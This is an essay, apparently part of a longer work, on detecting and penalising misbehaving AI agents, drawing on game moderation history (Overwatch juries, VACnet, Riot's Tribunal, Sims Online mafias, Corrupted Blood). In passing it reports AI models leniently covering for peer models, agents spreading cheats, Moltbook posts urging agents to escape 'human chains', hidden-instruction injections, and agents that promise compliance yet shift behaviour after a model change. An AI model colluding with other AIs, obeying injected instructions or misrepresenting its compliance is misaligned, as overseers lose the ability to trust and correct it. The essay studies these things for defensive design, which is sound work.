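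Requiring a unanimous vote to convict protects innocent players but lets more guilty ones go. Suppose five jurors vote independently, and each is right 90% of the time. If a majority is enough to convict, the jury would convict 99% of guilty players and about one innocent player in 117. If the vote has to be unanimous, it would convict 59% of guilty players and one innocent player in 100,000.

PCGamesN reported that in Overwatch's early days, investigators found evidence of disruption in 90% of the most heavily reported cases. PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters* quotes Valve's John McDonald as saying in 2018 that only 15–30% of player-submitted cases overall ended in a conviction. The other reporters may still have been honest, since a very good shot can look like a cheat to the person just shot, and some real cheats must have escaped because one juror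 had doubts.

Valve then built VACnet, a classifier that detects programs that aim a player's gun. It records how the player's view moves from half a second before each shot to a quarter of a second after, along with the weapon, the distance and the result. It uses data from 140 shots to estimate how likely a jury would be to convict the player. Checking everyone in the game's 600,000 daily matches took about 1,700 processors.

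Juries convicted in 80–95% of the cases that VACnet sent them. VACnet was trained on earlier verdicts, so the high rate shows mainly that it could predict jurors' decisions. The rate doesn't show how many cheaters VACnet missed, and McDonald acknowledged that subtle cheating was still hard to catch. When Valve quietly extended VACnet to another game mode, the conviction rate was 99% for a while because cheaters didn't yet know VACnet was in use there.

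At least one juror also used a program to judge cases. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Teenager identifies over 14,000 CS:GO cheaters with homebrewed AI* describes a player who trained a program on past verdicts and had it review 14,782 Overwatch cases, of which 14,515 led to a ban. The reporter found the success rate puzzling, and it is hard to tell how much the program contributed. If many jurors had done the same, VACnet would have learned from programs trained on earlier verdicts, and an old mistake could have lasted indefinitely.

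In August 2026, Valve brought back a version of Overwatch for a limited number of Counter-Strike 2 players. The software picks out suspicious moments, and the players answer four questions about them, according to PC Guru's *Még mindig nem CS:GO a CS2, de már az Overwatchot visszakaptuk* (2026). Their answers do not directly affect the suspect and mainly serve to train VACnet (Понікарчик, *Valve Returns Overwatch to CS2*, 2026). One careless juror can therefore no longer help convict anyone, but if many jurors make the same mistake, VACnet could learn it, and that could affect every later case.

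### AI models as judges

Riot also moved from a jury to software. By 2015, a program trained on past cases could tell offenders within five minutes what they had done. It often missed sarcasm and friendly teasing, so Riot had other systems check its findings before penalizing anyone.

Newer AI models understand context much better, and an operator can give them a rule that has never come up before. They are also cheap enough to use for minor disputes. In experiments by Ye and Steinhardt, even a tiny model made reports more useful. But like the other judges, AI models make mistakes. The classifier in Emergence AI's simulated towns mistook truthful complaints about theft for deception.

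A jury of AI models needs more care than a jury of people. Five jurors that run on the same model may all misread the evidence in the same way, so with the figures above they could convict one innocent agent in ten, even if the verdict had to be unanimous. Using models from different developers should help, though models trained on similar text may still share some mistakes. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports research suggesting that models may be lenient when asked to assess peer models.

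Jurors should also vote before they see one another's votes. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a way for agents to decide together what to accept into a shared collection of knowledge. In a simulation with a moderate number of unreliable agents, hiding the votes until everyone had voted raised the share of accepted items that were good from 74% to 83%. A tenth of the simulated agents copied the most respected voter by design, so the size of the gain depends on that assumption. But hiding votes takes little effort, and it made a bigger difference than any other part of the system.

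Players have mixed feelings about AI judges. Sparrow, Galwey and colleagues, in *Towards Ethical AI Moderation in Multiplayer Games*, held four workshops with participants ranging from experienced players to experts on AI policy and ethics. The participants compared AI moderation to an unreliable police force and an uncaring judge, and disagreed about whether a judge without emotions would be more consistent. Many could not tell how the AI reached decisions or how to appeal them. They preferred AI as a tireless assistant to human moderators. Four workshops cannot show how common these views are, but an operator can act on the complaint about unclear appeals.

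### When half the findings are wrong

Even when a detector is accurate, about half the agents it flags may have broken no rule. Suppose 2% of 10,000 agents break a rule, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 190 agents that broke the rule and 196 that didn't.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Did not break it | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |

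The detector flags 386 agents, and 196 of them are innocent. It rarely makes a mistake about any one innocent agent, but there are 49 times as many innocent agents as guilty ones. In general:

**share of findings that are correct = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × w)**

Here *b* is the share of agents that break the rule, *d* is the share of those the detector catches, and *w* is the share of innocent agents it wrongly flags. If 20% of agents broke the rule, 92% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Its flags are therefore much more reliable when it checks only agents that already have credible reports against them than when it checks everyone.

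The 2% is realistic for a game. In 2011, the Tribunal had punished just over 1.4% of League of Legends players, according to Ten Ton Hammer's *League of Legends reveals tribunal statistics to punish or pardon reported players*.

The error rate a company reports for its own system needs the same scrutiny. Lin told MIT Technology Review that Riot's automated system had a false-positive rate of 1 in 5,000. That would be about 13,400 of the game's 67 million players if he meant one innocent player in 5,000, but far fewer if he meant one penalty in 5,000.

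The more often an innocent agent is checked, the more likely it is to be falsely accused, and many reports can have this effect if each one triggers a check. If a daily check wrongly flags an innocent agent about 2% of the time and errors are independent, the agent has a 45% chance of at least one false accusation within 30 days.

A second check that is as accurate as the first and makes different mistakes will clear all but about four of the 196 innocent agents and still confirm about 180 of the 190 guilty ones. But a check that uses the same model to read the same log may repeat nearly all the false accusations.

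### When the errors come all at once

The calculation for repeated checks assumes that errors are random, but agents running on the same model may all do the same odd but harmless thing. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of innocent agents on average might flag none of them for 49 days, then all 9,800 on the fiftieth because an update changed how their model writes.

Games have had smaller versions of this problem. Dust2.us' *HAMBOOGA unbanned after Valve addresses false bans in update* reports that Valve wrongly banned a few Counter-Strike 2 players in December 2025, probably because they had assigned a particular turning command to a key. An earlier set of bans hit people whose AMD graphics software interfered with the game's code, according to HotHardware's *Valve Counter Strike 2 Ban Wave Obliterates Seemingly Innocent Accounts*. The players in each group had a setting or program in common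 but had not behaved suspiciously.

People who use AI agents have also been banned as a group. In *Account Disabled (403 ToS) After Unknowingly Using OpenClaw*, Chiu asked Google to restore an account it had closed over the use of OpenClaw. By then, Google was automatically reversing all its recent bans over such outside tools. These users may well have broken Google's terms, so the bans were not necessarily factual mistakes. But one decision had affected everyone who used these tools, and answering them one by one would have been slow.

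If an unusual number of flagged agents share a model, a version or a tool, the operator should pause the penalties and have a person examine a few of the cases. The agents may still be guilty, because a badly trained model can make thousands of agents commit the same offence.

Someone may also trigger the detector's errors deliberately. *Читеры нашли способ банить честных игроков в CS2. Античит попал в ловушку* (Antipov, 2026) describes allegations that cheaters in Counter-Strike 2 offer honest players easy kills through smoke, and that the automatic system then bans the honest players, presumably because hitting someone through smoke looks like using a cheat to see through it. Similarly, an agent that knows a classifier will flag some text could ask a rival to repeat it.

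### What an appeal needs

A deployer cannot answer an accusation without knowing what the agent allegedly did. Valve does not reveal what its anti-cheat software detected, because that would help people who write cheats, and its support staff cannot lift the bans, according to csdb.gg's *What to Do If You Get VAC Banned in CS:GO*. Wrongly banned players therefore have to hope that Valve notices its mistake, as it did in December 2025 and again in January 2026. An operator can usually show the deployer the relevant part of the log without explaining how the detector works. If an agent deleted a paragraph, the deleted text and the time of the deletion should be enough.

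The appeal also needs a new judge. Johnson's system sends a disputed decision to a panel that excludes the original reviewers. For AI judges, this should mean a different model, or a person when the penalty is severe, because a second copy of the first model would probably accept the same reasoning.

If the appeal succeeds, the operator has to undo everything that followed from the mistake. After Valve reversed some accidental bans in December 2023, players said that their "trust factor", which affects whom they play with, had dropped anyway (PCGamesN's *New Counter-Strike 2 update accidentally VAC bans people*). Other organisations may have acted on the verdict too. ESIC, which polices professional gaming, gave the coach Allan Petersen eight penalty points over a bug that some coaches had exploited, and Valve relied on that penalty to ban him for life from its major tournaments. ESIC's *Public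 Statement on Assessment of Out-of-Time Appeal by Allan “Rejin” Petersen* says its independent panel considered new evidence almost three years later, which a strict deadline would have prevented.

Agents can write appeals with almost no effort, so an operator should expect nearly every flagged agent to appeal. If all 386 did, a person spending ten minutes on each appeal would need about 64 hours. The operator could allow each deployer one appeal per finding and decide similar cases together. As with reports, an AI judge should look at the log before it reads the appeal.

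### Starting with small penalties

Operators can warn an agent, slow it down, remove some of its privileges, separate it from others, suspend it or ban it. Graduated sanctions start near the mild end of this scale and become harsher if the agent offends again or does something serious. Under the Tribunal, for example, a first offence brought a one-day suspension, and later ones could lead to a permanent ban.

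Mild first penalties make sense when half the findings may be wrong. If the operator bans an agent only after three findings, and the errors are independent, an innocent agent has about an 8-in-a-million chance of failing all three checks. An agent that breaks the rule each time has an 86% chance of being caught all three times. But requiring three findings protects innocent agents only from random errors. If the detector wrongly flags a habit of an innocent agent's model, that agent will fail every check. The operator should therefore look for a different kind of evidence before each harsher step.

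They also suit people who seldom misbehave. Lin's team found that about 1% of League of Legends players were consistently abusive, but those players produced only about 5% of the abuse. Most of it came from ordinary players having a bad day, so permanently banning the consistently abusive ones would have left nearly all of it.

Offenders also need a reason to improve. In League of Legends, Riot limited how much some offenders could chat and kept others out of ranked matches, the game's most competitive. Players who worked off these restrictions by the end of the season still received their season rewards, according to PC Gamer's *Riot tweaks League of Legends Ranked Rewards policies*.

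### Telling offenders what they did

Riot found that players who came back from a ban often did not know why they had received it, and carried on as before. When it then told offenders only the kind of behaviour they had been punished for, 50% avoided another punishable offence for the next three months. When it sent them a "reform card" with the chat log and the jury's judgement, 70% did (65% according to MIT Technology Review). With the automated system, which responded within minutes, the figure reached 92%.

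These are Riot's own figures, and the last step changed both the judge and the speed. Players who quit or moved to another account may have been counted as reformed, and some who had just had a bad day would have behaved better anyway. Still, the comparison between the first two groups supports showing people the evidence. According to Game Developer, some offenders wrote to apologise and ask how to improve, and when others complained on the forum about a ban, the community generally agreed with the punishment.

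Riot also tried to prevent offences with in-game messages. One message, warning players that teammates perform worse after harassment, reduced verbal abuse by 6.2% and offensive language by 11% when shown in red, but it had little effect in other colours. Lin considered the improvements too small and short-lived to change the game's culture.

### What a penalty does to an agent

An agent probably won't react to a colour, but it may follow a precise explanation better than a person would. An example is "You deleted another firm's text at 14:05; suggest changes instead." An agent that is still working can correct itself immediately, and if it keeps a memory file, it may also save the instruction. An agent that keeps no memory will start the next session without the instruction.

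For such an agent, most penalties work only by limiting the damage, or by giving the deployer a reason to intervene.

| Penalty | What it may do to the deployer | What it does to an agent that forgets |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Prompts a repair | Nothing after the session ends |
| Slowing | Delays the work | Reduces the damage per hour |
| Loss of privileges | Rules out some tasks | Prevents one kind of damage |
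| Separation | Cuts off useful partners | Moves the damage elsewhere |
| Suspension | Stops the work for a time | Postpones the damage |
| Ban | Costs the account | Ends the damage from that account |

Slowing is more useful against agents than against people. If a faulty agent makes 30 bad edits an hour and a moderator takes four hours to respond, the moderator will find 120 bad edits. If the software limits the agent to three edits an hour after the first warning sign, the moderator will find about 12. An agent slowed by mistake can still work while someone checks.

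A fixed suspension is less useful for agents than for people. A person may calm down in a day, but an agent with the same model and instructions will probably come back and do the same thing. The operator could instead end the suspension when the deployer explains what has changed and the agent passes a test. A deployer who fixes the problem in ten minutes could then bring the agent back quickly.

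Any deterrent effect depends on whether the deployer notices the penalty and cares about it, and on how easily they can replace the account. The law may not add much pressure yet. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to act but not who is legally responsible for it.

### A scale designed for agents

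Johnson's Deliberative Curation system has graduated penalties designed for agents that may not remember being penalized. The system first warns an agent, then limits how often it may act, then suspends some of its privileges, and finally bans it. Minor problems with an agent's contributions count for little, while abusing the system or coordinating with others to manipulate it counts for more. The software enforces each restriction, and the agent or its deployer can look up the agent's current status. At the more serious levels, the system also notifies the deployer.

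Johnson treats broken agents separately. An agent that keeps submitting duplicates because of a bug goes into quarantine, where its votes count for less and its contributions wait at the back of the queue. The malfunction counts as an offence only if nobody repairs the agent in time, and the ordinary penalties then apply.

The system uses an agent's errors to tell whether it is broken or hostile, since random errors suggest a fault and systematic ones suggest intent. This test could mistake a fault for intent, because SpaceMolt's myCrystalMiner accounts behaved very regularly but probably just had a faulty script. The operator would do better to contact the deployer at the first warning, since a warning sent only to a forgetful agent may never reach anyone who can fix the problem.

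Johnson tested parts of the system in a simulation of 100 agents that assessed 1,000 items over 500 rounds. The agents were simple programs, not AI models, and each had a fixed type of behaviour, such as honest, lazy or malicious. With a moderate number of bad agents, 83% of the items the full system accepted were good, compared with 79% of those accepted by an ordinary majority vote. With many bad agents, the figures were 81% and 74%.

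Switching the penalties off made no difference to these results, because no agent in any run collected enough offences to receive even the mildest one. Johnson calls the penalties untested, but the paper also reports that 3–7% of honest and broken agents wrongly received serious penalties, which cannot be right if no agent received any. The penalty scale is a sensible proposal, but there is no evidence yet that it improves agents' behaviour or that its steps are set at the right levels.

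A scale based on conduct also cannot deal with an agent that follows every procedure but confidently submits false information, as Johnson acknowledges. Someone still has to check whether the contributions are true.

### Penalties that nobody announces

An operator can also punish an agent without telling it, for example by showing its posts only to itself. An offender who does not know about the penalty has no reason to open a new account. An operator can secretly separate offenders from other users too. An essay published by Harvard reports that Valve matched suspected cheaters with one another instead of banning them, and that complaints about cheating fell.

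For an honest player, this could be worse than a short ban, because a mistaken classification would put them in match after match with cheats and they could not appeal a penalty they did not know about. In the worked example, all 196 wrongly flagged agents would be in that position. They might keep posting answers that nobody sees, while their deployers pay for the computing without knowing why no one replies. Another firm that relies on those answers could also lose money.

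Secrecy also works poorly against the deployers it targets. Someone with 100 accounts can post from one and check from another whether the post appears, and an agent can repeat this test every few minutes. A deployer with a single honest agent is much less likely to discover a restriction. An operator might reasonably hide a restriction for a few hours while it traces a coordinated attack, but it should set a time limit in advance and then tell everyone affected, including those it has cleared.

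## Keeping reputation scores

Many people who spoil things for others never do anything bad enough to earn a penalty. Their behaviour can still lower their reputation score, a running number that summarises past conduct and affects what a participant may do. An operator can display the score as a warning, use it to decide who may trade or edit, or match participants with similar scores. *A Framework for Building Reputation Systems* describes such scores as a substitute for the cues people use to judge one another in person.

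The operator has to decide what raises and lowers the score, who may rate whom, how long old conduct counts, where newcomers start and who can see the result. Letting old offenses expire gives offenders a reason to improve, but they can expire too soon. In Ultima Online, eight hours of play cleared a murder from a player's record. A person might need several evenings to play that long, but an agent that never logs off could do it three times a day.

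A score that can fall below a newcomer's starting level encourages whitewashing, or escaping a bad score by opening a new account. Koster (2006), in *Rep systems*, argues that systems based on negative feedback always collapse for this reason. "Always" seems too strong, since the argument depends on new accounts being easy to get. An operator that can't make them hard to get could start everyone at zero and record only good conduct, but then an honest newcomer would have the same score as the worst offender.

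### Red links in The Sims Online

The Sims Online, a 2002 game about building houses and meeting the neighbours, let players rate each other positively or negatively. Gordon Walton, one of its chief designers, had earlier been responsible for Trammel in Ultima Online, and the team again tried to prevent griefing in software. According to *Digital Dystopia* (Steen, Davies and colleagues, 2006), all land was private, owners could ban anyone from their lot, and a character trapped in a room could walk through anyone blocking the exit.

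But players could also declare one another untrustworthy. Boing Boing (2009) explains that an untrusted player's face then appeared circled in bright red among the trusted ones. A group calling itself the Sims Mafia used this to extort money from newcomers. Koster's *Don't Display Negative Karma* reprints Randy Farmer's account, in which a member would tell a newcomer to hand over all their game money within five minutes, or the whole group would mark them red and nobody would play with them. Three members had already marked the newcomer red as a demonstration, and promised to turn the marks green on payment.

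The threat worked because the group lost nothing by giving a red mark, and a newcomer had no friends whose green marks could outweigh it. Established players suffered too. The Los Angeles Times article *Online Games Can Stimulate Real-World Pain* describes mafias gathering members to pile red marks on someone who had spent hours building a reputation. The mafias said in their defense that they punished griefers whom the company ignored.

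It is unclear how much damage the mafias did. Farmer says newcomers typically responded by deciding that the game wasn't worth $10 a month. A commenter on Koster's post, Yukon Sam, replied that the mafias had far less impact than they imagined, because most players ignored the ratings once they saw how easy they were to abuse. Both may be right, since a newcomer wouldn't have known to ignore the ratings. Subscriptions fell from about 80,000 at the game's first anniversary to 57,500 in April 2004, but Steen and colleagues blame much of the decline on boring play.

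Richard Bartle suggested a fix in the same discussion. Each player would see ratings only from people whose past ratings were similar to their own, so the mafia's red marks would have little effect on anyone who disagreed with them. Another commenter pointed out that newcomers, who need warnings most, would get none because they have not rated anyone yet.

A simpler proposal was to accept ratings only from people who have dealt with each other. This would have stopped three strangers from marking a newcomer in advance. It is weaker against agents, because a deployer's accounts can deal with one another repeatedly. The operator should therefore ignore ratings between those accounts and, as with reports, count only one rating per deployer.

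### Dota 2's behaviour score

In Dota 2, Valve's game for two teams of five, players can report or commend each other after a match. Valve combines the results into a behaviour score, which for years ran up to 10,000. In 2017 it tried to protect beginners by matching them with consistently friendly players. PCGamesN reports that the friendly players grew frustrated with teammates who didn't understand the game, and a few tried to lower their own scores to avoid being matched with beginners. In October, Valve's *Product Update* (2017) announced that behaviour would count in matchmaking mainly for a very small percentage of the most offensive players.

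Valve later cut off chat for players with scores below 3,000. It said that hardly anyone would fall that low without consistently harming others' games, according to PC Gamer's *Dota 2's latest update makes more MMR changes and cuts off chat*. It also hoped the restriction would warn players whose behaviour was getting worse. A later redesign added a separate score for communication and raised both maximums to 12,000. Hawk Live lists item rewards, ranked matches and the right to pause among the features that then depended on behaviour.

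The right to pause soon caused trouble. esports.gg retells a player's story in which the person with the highest score in a match paused it and went to eat, and the other nine could not unpause for over an hour because their scores were lower. Valve then let anyone resume after five seconds. A high score for past politeness had given one player power over the others, but it did not ensure that the player would use that power well.

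Ratings also depend on how freely people report. A professional player, Quinn, told Dot Esports that everyone in top-level matches was reporting everyone else, and that commendations could not offset the reports. He predicted that most professionals would fall below 3,000 within about two weeks and lose access to ranked play. This was one player's forecast, but it shows why a fixed threshold is risky when a whole group changes its reporting habits.

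There is little evidence on whether the score improves anyone's conduct. WIN.gg's *Is Dota 2 really better with a high behavior score?* describes how its writer's score fell below 2,000 after regular arguments with teammates and climbed back to around 10,000. So players can recover, but this one case doesn't show that the score caused the recovery.

### Leaving the badly behaved to each other

Dota 2 also has a low-priority queue, which keeps offenders apart from other players. The game puts players there for abandoning matches, standing idle or misusing their characters' abilities, among other things. To get out, they must win a set number of matches in a restricted format. Anyone who teams up with them must join the queue too, and Steam Support says its staff never remove the penalty. According to Taifalos, in *What is low priority in Dota 2*, a burst of reports is enough to put a player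 in the queue, whatever their behaviour score. Some players are there only because they disconnected too often.

Putting abusive players in a separate queue can protect ordinary players very well. Suppose 1% of players are abusive and each match has ten players. With random matching, an ordinary player meets at least one abuser in about 9% of matches (1 − 0.99⁹). If all the abusers are in the separate queue, that falls to zero. But an ordinary player sent there by mistake meets abusers in every match, and must win matches with the teammates least likely to cooperate.

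A small queue also means long waits. Sportskeeda complains that Dota 2 often matches players with very different behaviour scores, either because too few people are available or because Valve wants to keep waits short.

In The Escapist, Allen Varney imagined a harsher version, in which griefers can see only other griefers and can return by harassing the rest into quitting. He wondered whether the winner would come back as a "hardened super-griefer". This worry is more plausible with agents. The Grok agents in Emergence AI's towns behaved far worse among themselves than in mixed groups, and if the cheats in the DeepMind experiment had shared a separate area, they could have spent their time exchanging exploits. Operators should probably isolate a faulty agent in a test area of its own.

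### What Moltbook's votes measure

Each account on Moltbook has a karma score meant to reflect how much others value its contributions. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. They found that 97.3% of the comments had no upvotes, and that posts received 3.16 million upvotes but only 19,340 downvotes. Downvotes have remained rare. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, whose data run to October 2026, found that they made up 0.31% of 13.5 million votes, compared with a typical 10–20% on Reddit.

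The agents' instructions seem to explain this. Every 30 minutes, an agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook and works through it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored general advice to upvote good posts until Moltbook made it a step on the checklist. An operator can therefore get more votes by asking for them, but an agent that votes because voting is on its checklist may not have judged whether the post is good.

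The same researchers conclude that votes carry no information about quality, partly because upvotes barely depend on a post's length or whether it contains a link. That is weak evidence, since neither length nor a link makes a post good. Their figures on karma are more convincing. The account with the most karma in their data had 235,000 points and four posts. They found practically no correlation between karma and followers (0.001), while *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found a moderate one (0.43) and called karma a robust indicator of trust. A few accounts with enormous karma can distort a correlation, which may explain the difference. Neither correlation shows whether karma indicates trust, since an account can have many followers without being trustworthy.

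### Attacks with the highest scores

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments over nine days. Posts that the researchers' software classified as attacks had an average score of 309, six times that of other posts. The four highest-scoring posts on the site were all social engineering, or attempts to manipulate someone into doing what the attacker wants. One urged agents to break free from "human chains". The researchers conclude that philosophical appeals work better than technical tricks.

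The scores are unreliable evidence for this. The top post had 730,718 points, but the most upvotes on any post in Zerhoudi and colleagues' larger collection was 7,858. Moltbook may have corrected the counts or removed the posts in the meantime. During the nine days, an agent published working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once. Zhang and colleagues' software flagged 15,915 attacks, so the top four posts must account for at least 56% of the points that attack posts received. If those votes were fake, the sixfold difference might shrink considerably or disappear.

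About 17% of responses to attacks discussed them as interesting philosophy, 7.5% warned against or reported them, and 4.9% went along with them. An agent that agrees in a comment may not act on it, but 4.9% could be enough for an attacker who can post thousands of times. Some attacks were technical. Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* reports that more than 2% of the content its researchers examined tried to manipulate agents through hidden instructions. The worst offenders, such as an agent called TheHackerMan, were following people's instructions.

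Groups of accounts could also promote a post together. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination in 3,734 agents, or 13.7%, including one operation that posted the same text 2,411 times under 136 names. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) followed 11,874 agents and 57,465 posts over 30 days. Posts on which several agents acted at nearly the same time received about six times as much early engagement as similar posts. Part of this difference is automatic, because a burst of votes and comments is itself engagement. Those posts also appeared more often in Moltbook's feeds, which is closer to what a manipulator wants, but good posts can attract sudden crowds too.

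A high score on Moltbook did not show who was using an account. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes a database error, since repaired, that let anyone take over any agent, including one with 502,223 karma and 18 followers. The database listed about 17,000 owners for 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each.

### A new model under an old name

Someone who has traded honestly for years will probably trade honestly tomorrow, because people's personalities don't change overnight. Accounts can be sold, and an AI agent can likewise change owners, but an agent might also have a different model or new instructions by tomorrow and still use the same name.

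*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when only an agent's model changes. Three models received the same description of a rule-abiding assistant and the same memories of having resisted pressure. Each then faced workplace decisions, such as whether to skip a required step when a manager pushed it to. Across 5,760 runs, some changes of model significantly altered how often the agent followed the rules, and others did not. The description and memories helped one model a great deal but barely helped the other two.

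Asking the agents beforehand would not have revealed any of this, because they promised full compliance on all three models. An operator therefore has to test an agent's behavior after changing its model. The experiment covered only three models and one character, so it can't show how common such shifts are.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) holds that an agent remains the same agent after such a change because its identity, memory and code persist. This makes sense for deciding who must finish a job or repay a debt, but it is a poor basis for predicting conduct because, as the paper acknowledges, the model shapes current behaviour.

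Suppose an agent has completed 200 transactions without a fault, and its deployer then gives it a new model. The operator calculates its score like this:

**score = (good transactions + 1) ÷ (all transactions + 2)**

Agents with a reputation score of at least 95% may trade without supervision. The operator can keep an agent's old record, erase it, or discount it, for example by counting 200 past transactions as 20.

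| Old record | Score after the change | If every fifth transaction now fails | If none fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 99.5% | Supervision returns after 13 failures | No supervision |
| Erased | 50% | Supervision never ends | Supervision ends after 18 transactions |
| Discounted | 95.5% | Supervision returns after 1 failure | No supervision |

Keeping the record exposes 13 customers to a bad model before the operator reacts. Erasing it protects them but punishes a deployer for what may be an improvement, which gives deployers a strong reason to hide the change of model. Discounting looks best here, partly because counting the record as 20 leaves the agent so close to the threshold that one failure would end its freedom, though a good agent would also lose its freedom after one unlucky failure. The operator could set the discount by having the new model repeat a sample of old tasks, and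 keep more of the record if the results are similar.

A new model shouldn't erase bad marks too, because a deployer could then clear an agent's record by switching models every week. The deployer's own record should keep the bad marks, even if the agent gets another chance.

The formula also treats a sale worth one credit like a sale worth a thousand. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses when an agent gains more by exploiting a good reputation than by keeping it. The agent can take what others have entrusted to it, abandon the account and, if new identities are easy to create, build up another. So 200 tiny sales should not qualify an agent to handle a huge one, whichever model it runs on.

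### Records that travel between operators

In November 2007, Varney proposed a "Griefer Standard", a common data format that game companies could use to identify griefers to each other. If the games' terms allowed companies to share griefers' profiles, complaints could work like criminal records. He later imagined volunteers circulating lists of banned players, but expected this to fail in all but the most popular worlds because it would not scale.

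The closest current equivalent for agents is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for keeping identities and ratings on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. It went live in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings on three blockchains by mid-May. But on each blockchain, at most 15% of the agents had a valid registration file and a working service.

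The ratings were worse. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, behaved like coordinated fake accounts. Removing their ratings would leave 16% of rated agents on Ethereum and 87% on Base with no ratings at all. The software stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do it from another address. A fake rating typically cost between 0.3 and 5.5 cents. *AgentValve* (2026) notes that a single perfect rating lifts the median agent above a typical trust threshold of 90, and that more than 98% of ratings include no proof of payment or link to a task. Identities can also be transferred, so a buyer can acquire a clean record along with the name.

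Requiring proof of payment would make fakes more expensive, although a deployer can pay its own accounts and get most of the money back. *AgentValve* proposes limiting a group's influence to the amount of trust that honest agents outside the group have given it. Creating more accounts inside the group would then not increase its influence.

Better ratings would make sharing them more attractive. A small wiki can't investigate every visitor, so it benefits from what other sites have learned. A warning from DseWiki's moderator, for example, could have helped the other sites where OpenAI's agents left messages. Honest agents would also benefit, because they could bring a good record to a new place and avoid weeks of suspicion.

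But a false finding would count against its subject everywhere, and each operator might add its own penalty, as Valve did after ESIC's verdict on Allan Petersen. Under ERC-8004, the rated agent can reply to a false rating, but only the reviewer can revoke the rating, and the record stays visible even then.

Sharing scores across games would also have made the Sims Mafia's attacks far more harmful, since one set of red marks could have shut a victim out of every game. Rival firms could do the same to a competitor's agents. If one company ran the registry, it could correct errors, but it could also decide who does business anywhere. A blockchain would avoid giving one company that power, but nobody could delete a false rating. Either way, established deployers would bring long records to every platform, and a new competitor couldn't match them.

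Even accurate records can mislead, because operators have different rules. AetherWraith's attack on a station was legitimate play in SpaceMolt, but a low score for "destroying others' property" could keep the same agent out of a shared folder. Xiong and colleagues found a similar problem in ERC-8004, where one number may measure how often a service is online and another how often it succeeds. Operators would do better to share a dated description of what happened, with the evidence, the model involved and any appeal, and let each recipient decide whether it matters under its own rules. The description should also expire, perhaps sooner if the agent has changed models.

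## Containing outbreaks and undoing damage

Reports, trials and reputation scores deal with one case at a time, and some harm spreads too fast for that. In the DeepMind experiment, a method of cheating spread through a swarm of agents in 27 minutes.

Suppose a harmful object, or a harmful message that agents pass on, doubles in number every minute. After half an hour there are about a billion copies (2³⁰). If the operator then deletes 99% of them, the rest will grow back to a billion in less than seven minutes. The operator therefore has to stop the copying before deleting the copies. It also has to decide beforehand who may stop the copying, because there will be no time to decide during the outbreak.

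### A plague that escaped

On September 13, 2005, Blizzard, the developer of World of Warcraft, opened a new area called Zul'Gurub. The monster at the end of it, Hakkar, infected players with a disease called Corrupted Blood, which drained their health and jumped to anyone nearby. The designers only wanted to make one fight harder for strong characters. Lofgren and Fefferman (2007), in *The untapped potential of virtual game worlds*, describe how the disease got out:

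1. Many players had pets that fought beside them. Losing a pet was costly, so players dismissed infected pets, which put them into storage.
2. A stored pet kept the disease. One of Blizzard's engineers says in PC Gamer's *How Blizzard coped with World of Warcraft's blood plague* that the designers forgot to clear it.
3. Players teleported to a crowded capital city and summoned their pets, which infected everyone around them.
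4. The disease also infected the cities' computer-run shopkeepers and guards. Blizzard had made these characters very tough so that players could not murder them, so they survived and went on infecting people.

Lofgren and Fefferman estimate that each case in the capitals led to about 100 more per hour, although they knew few of the game's actual settings for the disease. Shopkeepers remained infectious, and players with healing powers kept reviving the dead, who caught the disease again. Otherwise, the two researchers think, the plague might have burned out as weak characters died and others fled.

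Some players spread the disease deliberately by infecting themselves and teleporting from city to city. One of them told GamesRadar+ (*There was just a panic*) that seeing an abandoned capital gave "a smug sense of satisfaction". Others ran a clinic at the entrance to the city of Stormwind and cured anyone who came. That worked for about a day, until players from the enemy faction started killing characters there.

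Blizzard tried to isolate infected players. According to Lofgren and Fefferman, this failed because the disease was so contagious, because the company could not properly seal off part of the world, and probably because players resisted. Blizzard ended the outbreak by resetting the servers several times and removing the disease, but PC Gamer reports that fully repairing the damage took nearly a month. The developers had to choose between checking every pet on every server and adding clumsy code to check each pet when its owner summoned it. They eventually made pets immune.

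A malicious instruction saved in an agent's memory file survives a restart, much as the infection survived in stored pets. The closest equivalent to the shopkeepers is an operator's own bot, such as one that summarises a forum for new arrivals, because other agents trust it and the operator may have exempted it from the usual checks. Helpful agents could also prolong an outbreak, as the healers did, if they warn others about a malicious message by quoting it in full.

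### Second Life's replicating objects

Residents of Second Life can add small programs called scripts to the things they build. Many legitimate products depend on scripts that make objects create other objects. On October 23, 2005, a resident released a sphere named GriefSpawn that kept copying itself until every server had crashed. The Escapist's *The Day the Grid Disappeared* cites reports of 5.4 billion copies, a number one sphere can reach in only about 32 doublings.

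The sphere's creator belonged to W-Hat, a group known for harassing other residents with its constructions. A related group later organised its own scripted attacks that covered people's screens with images or crashed whole regions.

Linden Lab used a new version of Second Life, due the next day, to stop objects from passing their contents to one another except on their owner's land. The change broke many honest residents' products, and the company soon reversed it. When attackers tried again that autumn, Linden Lab stopped the spread with what Engadget's *Second Life team halts griefer onslaught* (2005) calls a virtual "firewall". Freedom to Tinker's *G-Men Called on W-Hats for WMVD*, which relies on a Second Life newspaper, says the company took parts of the world offline as a firebreak.

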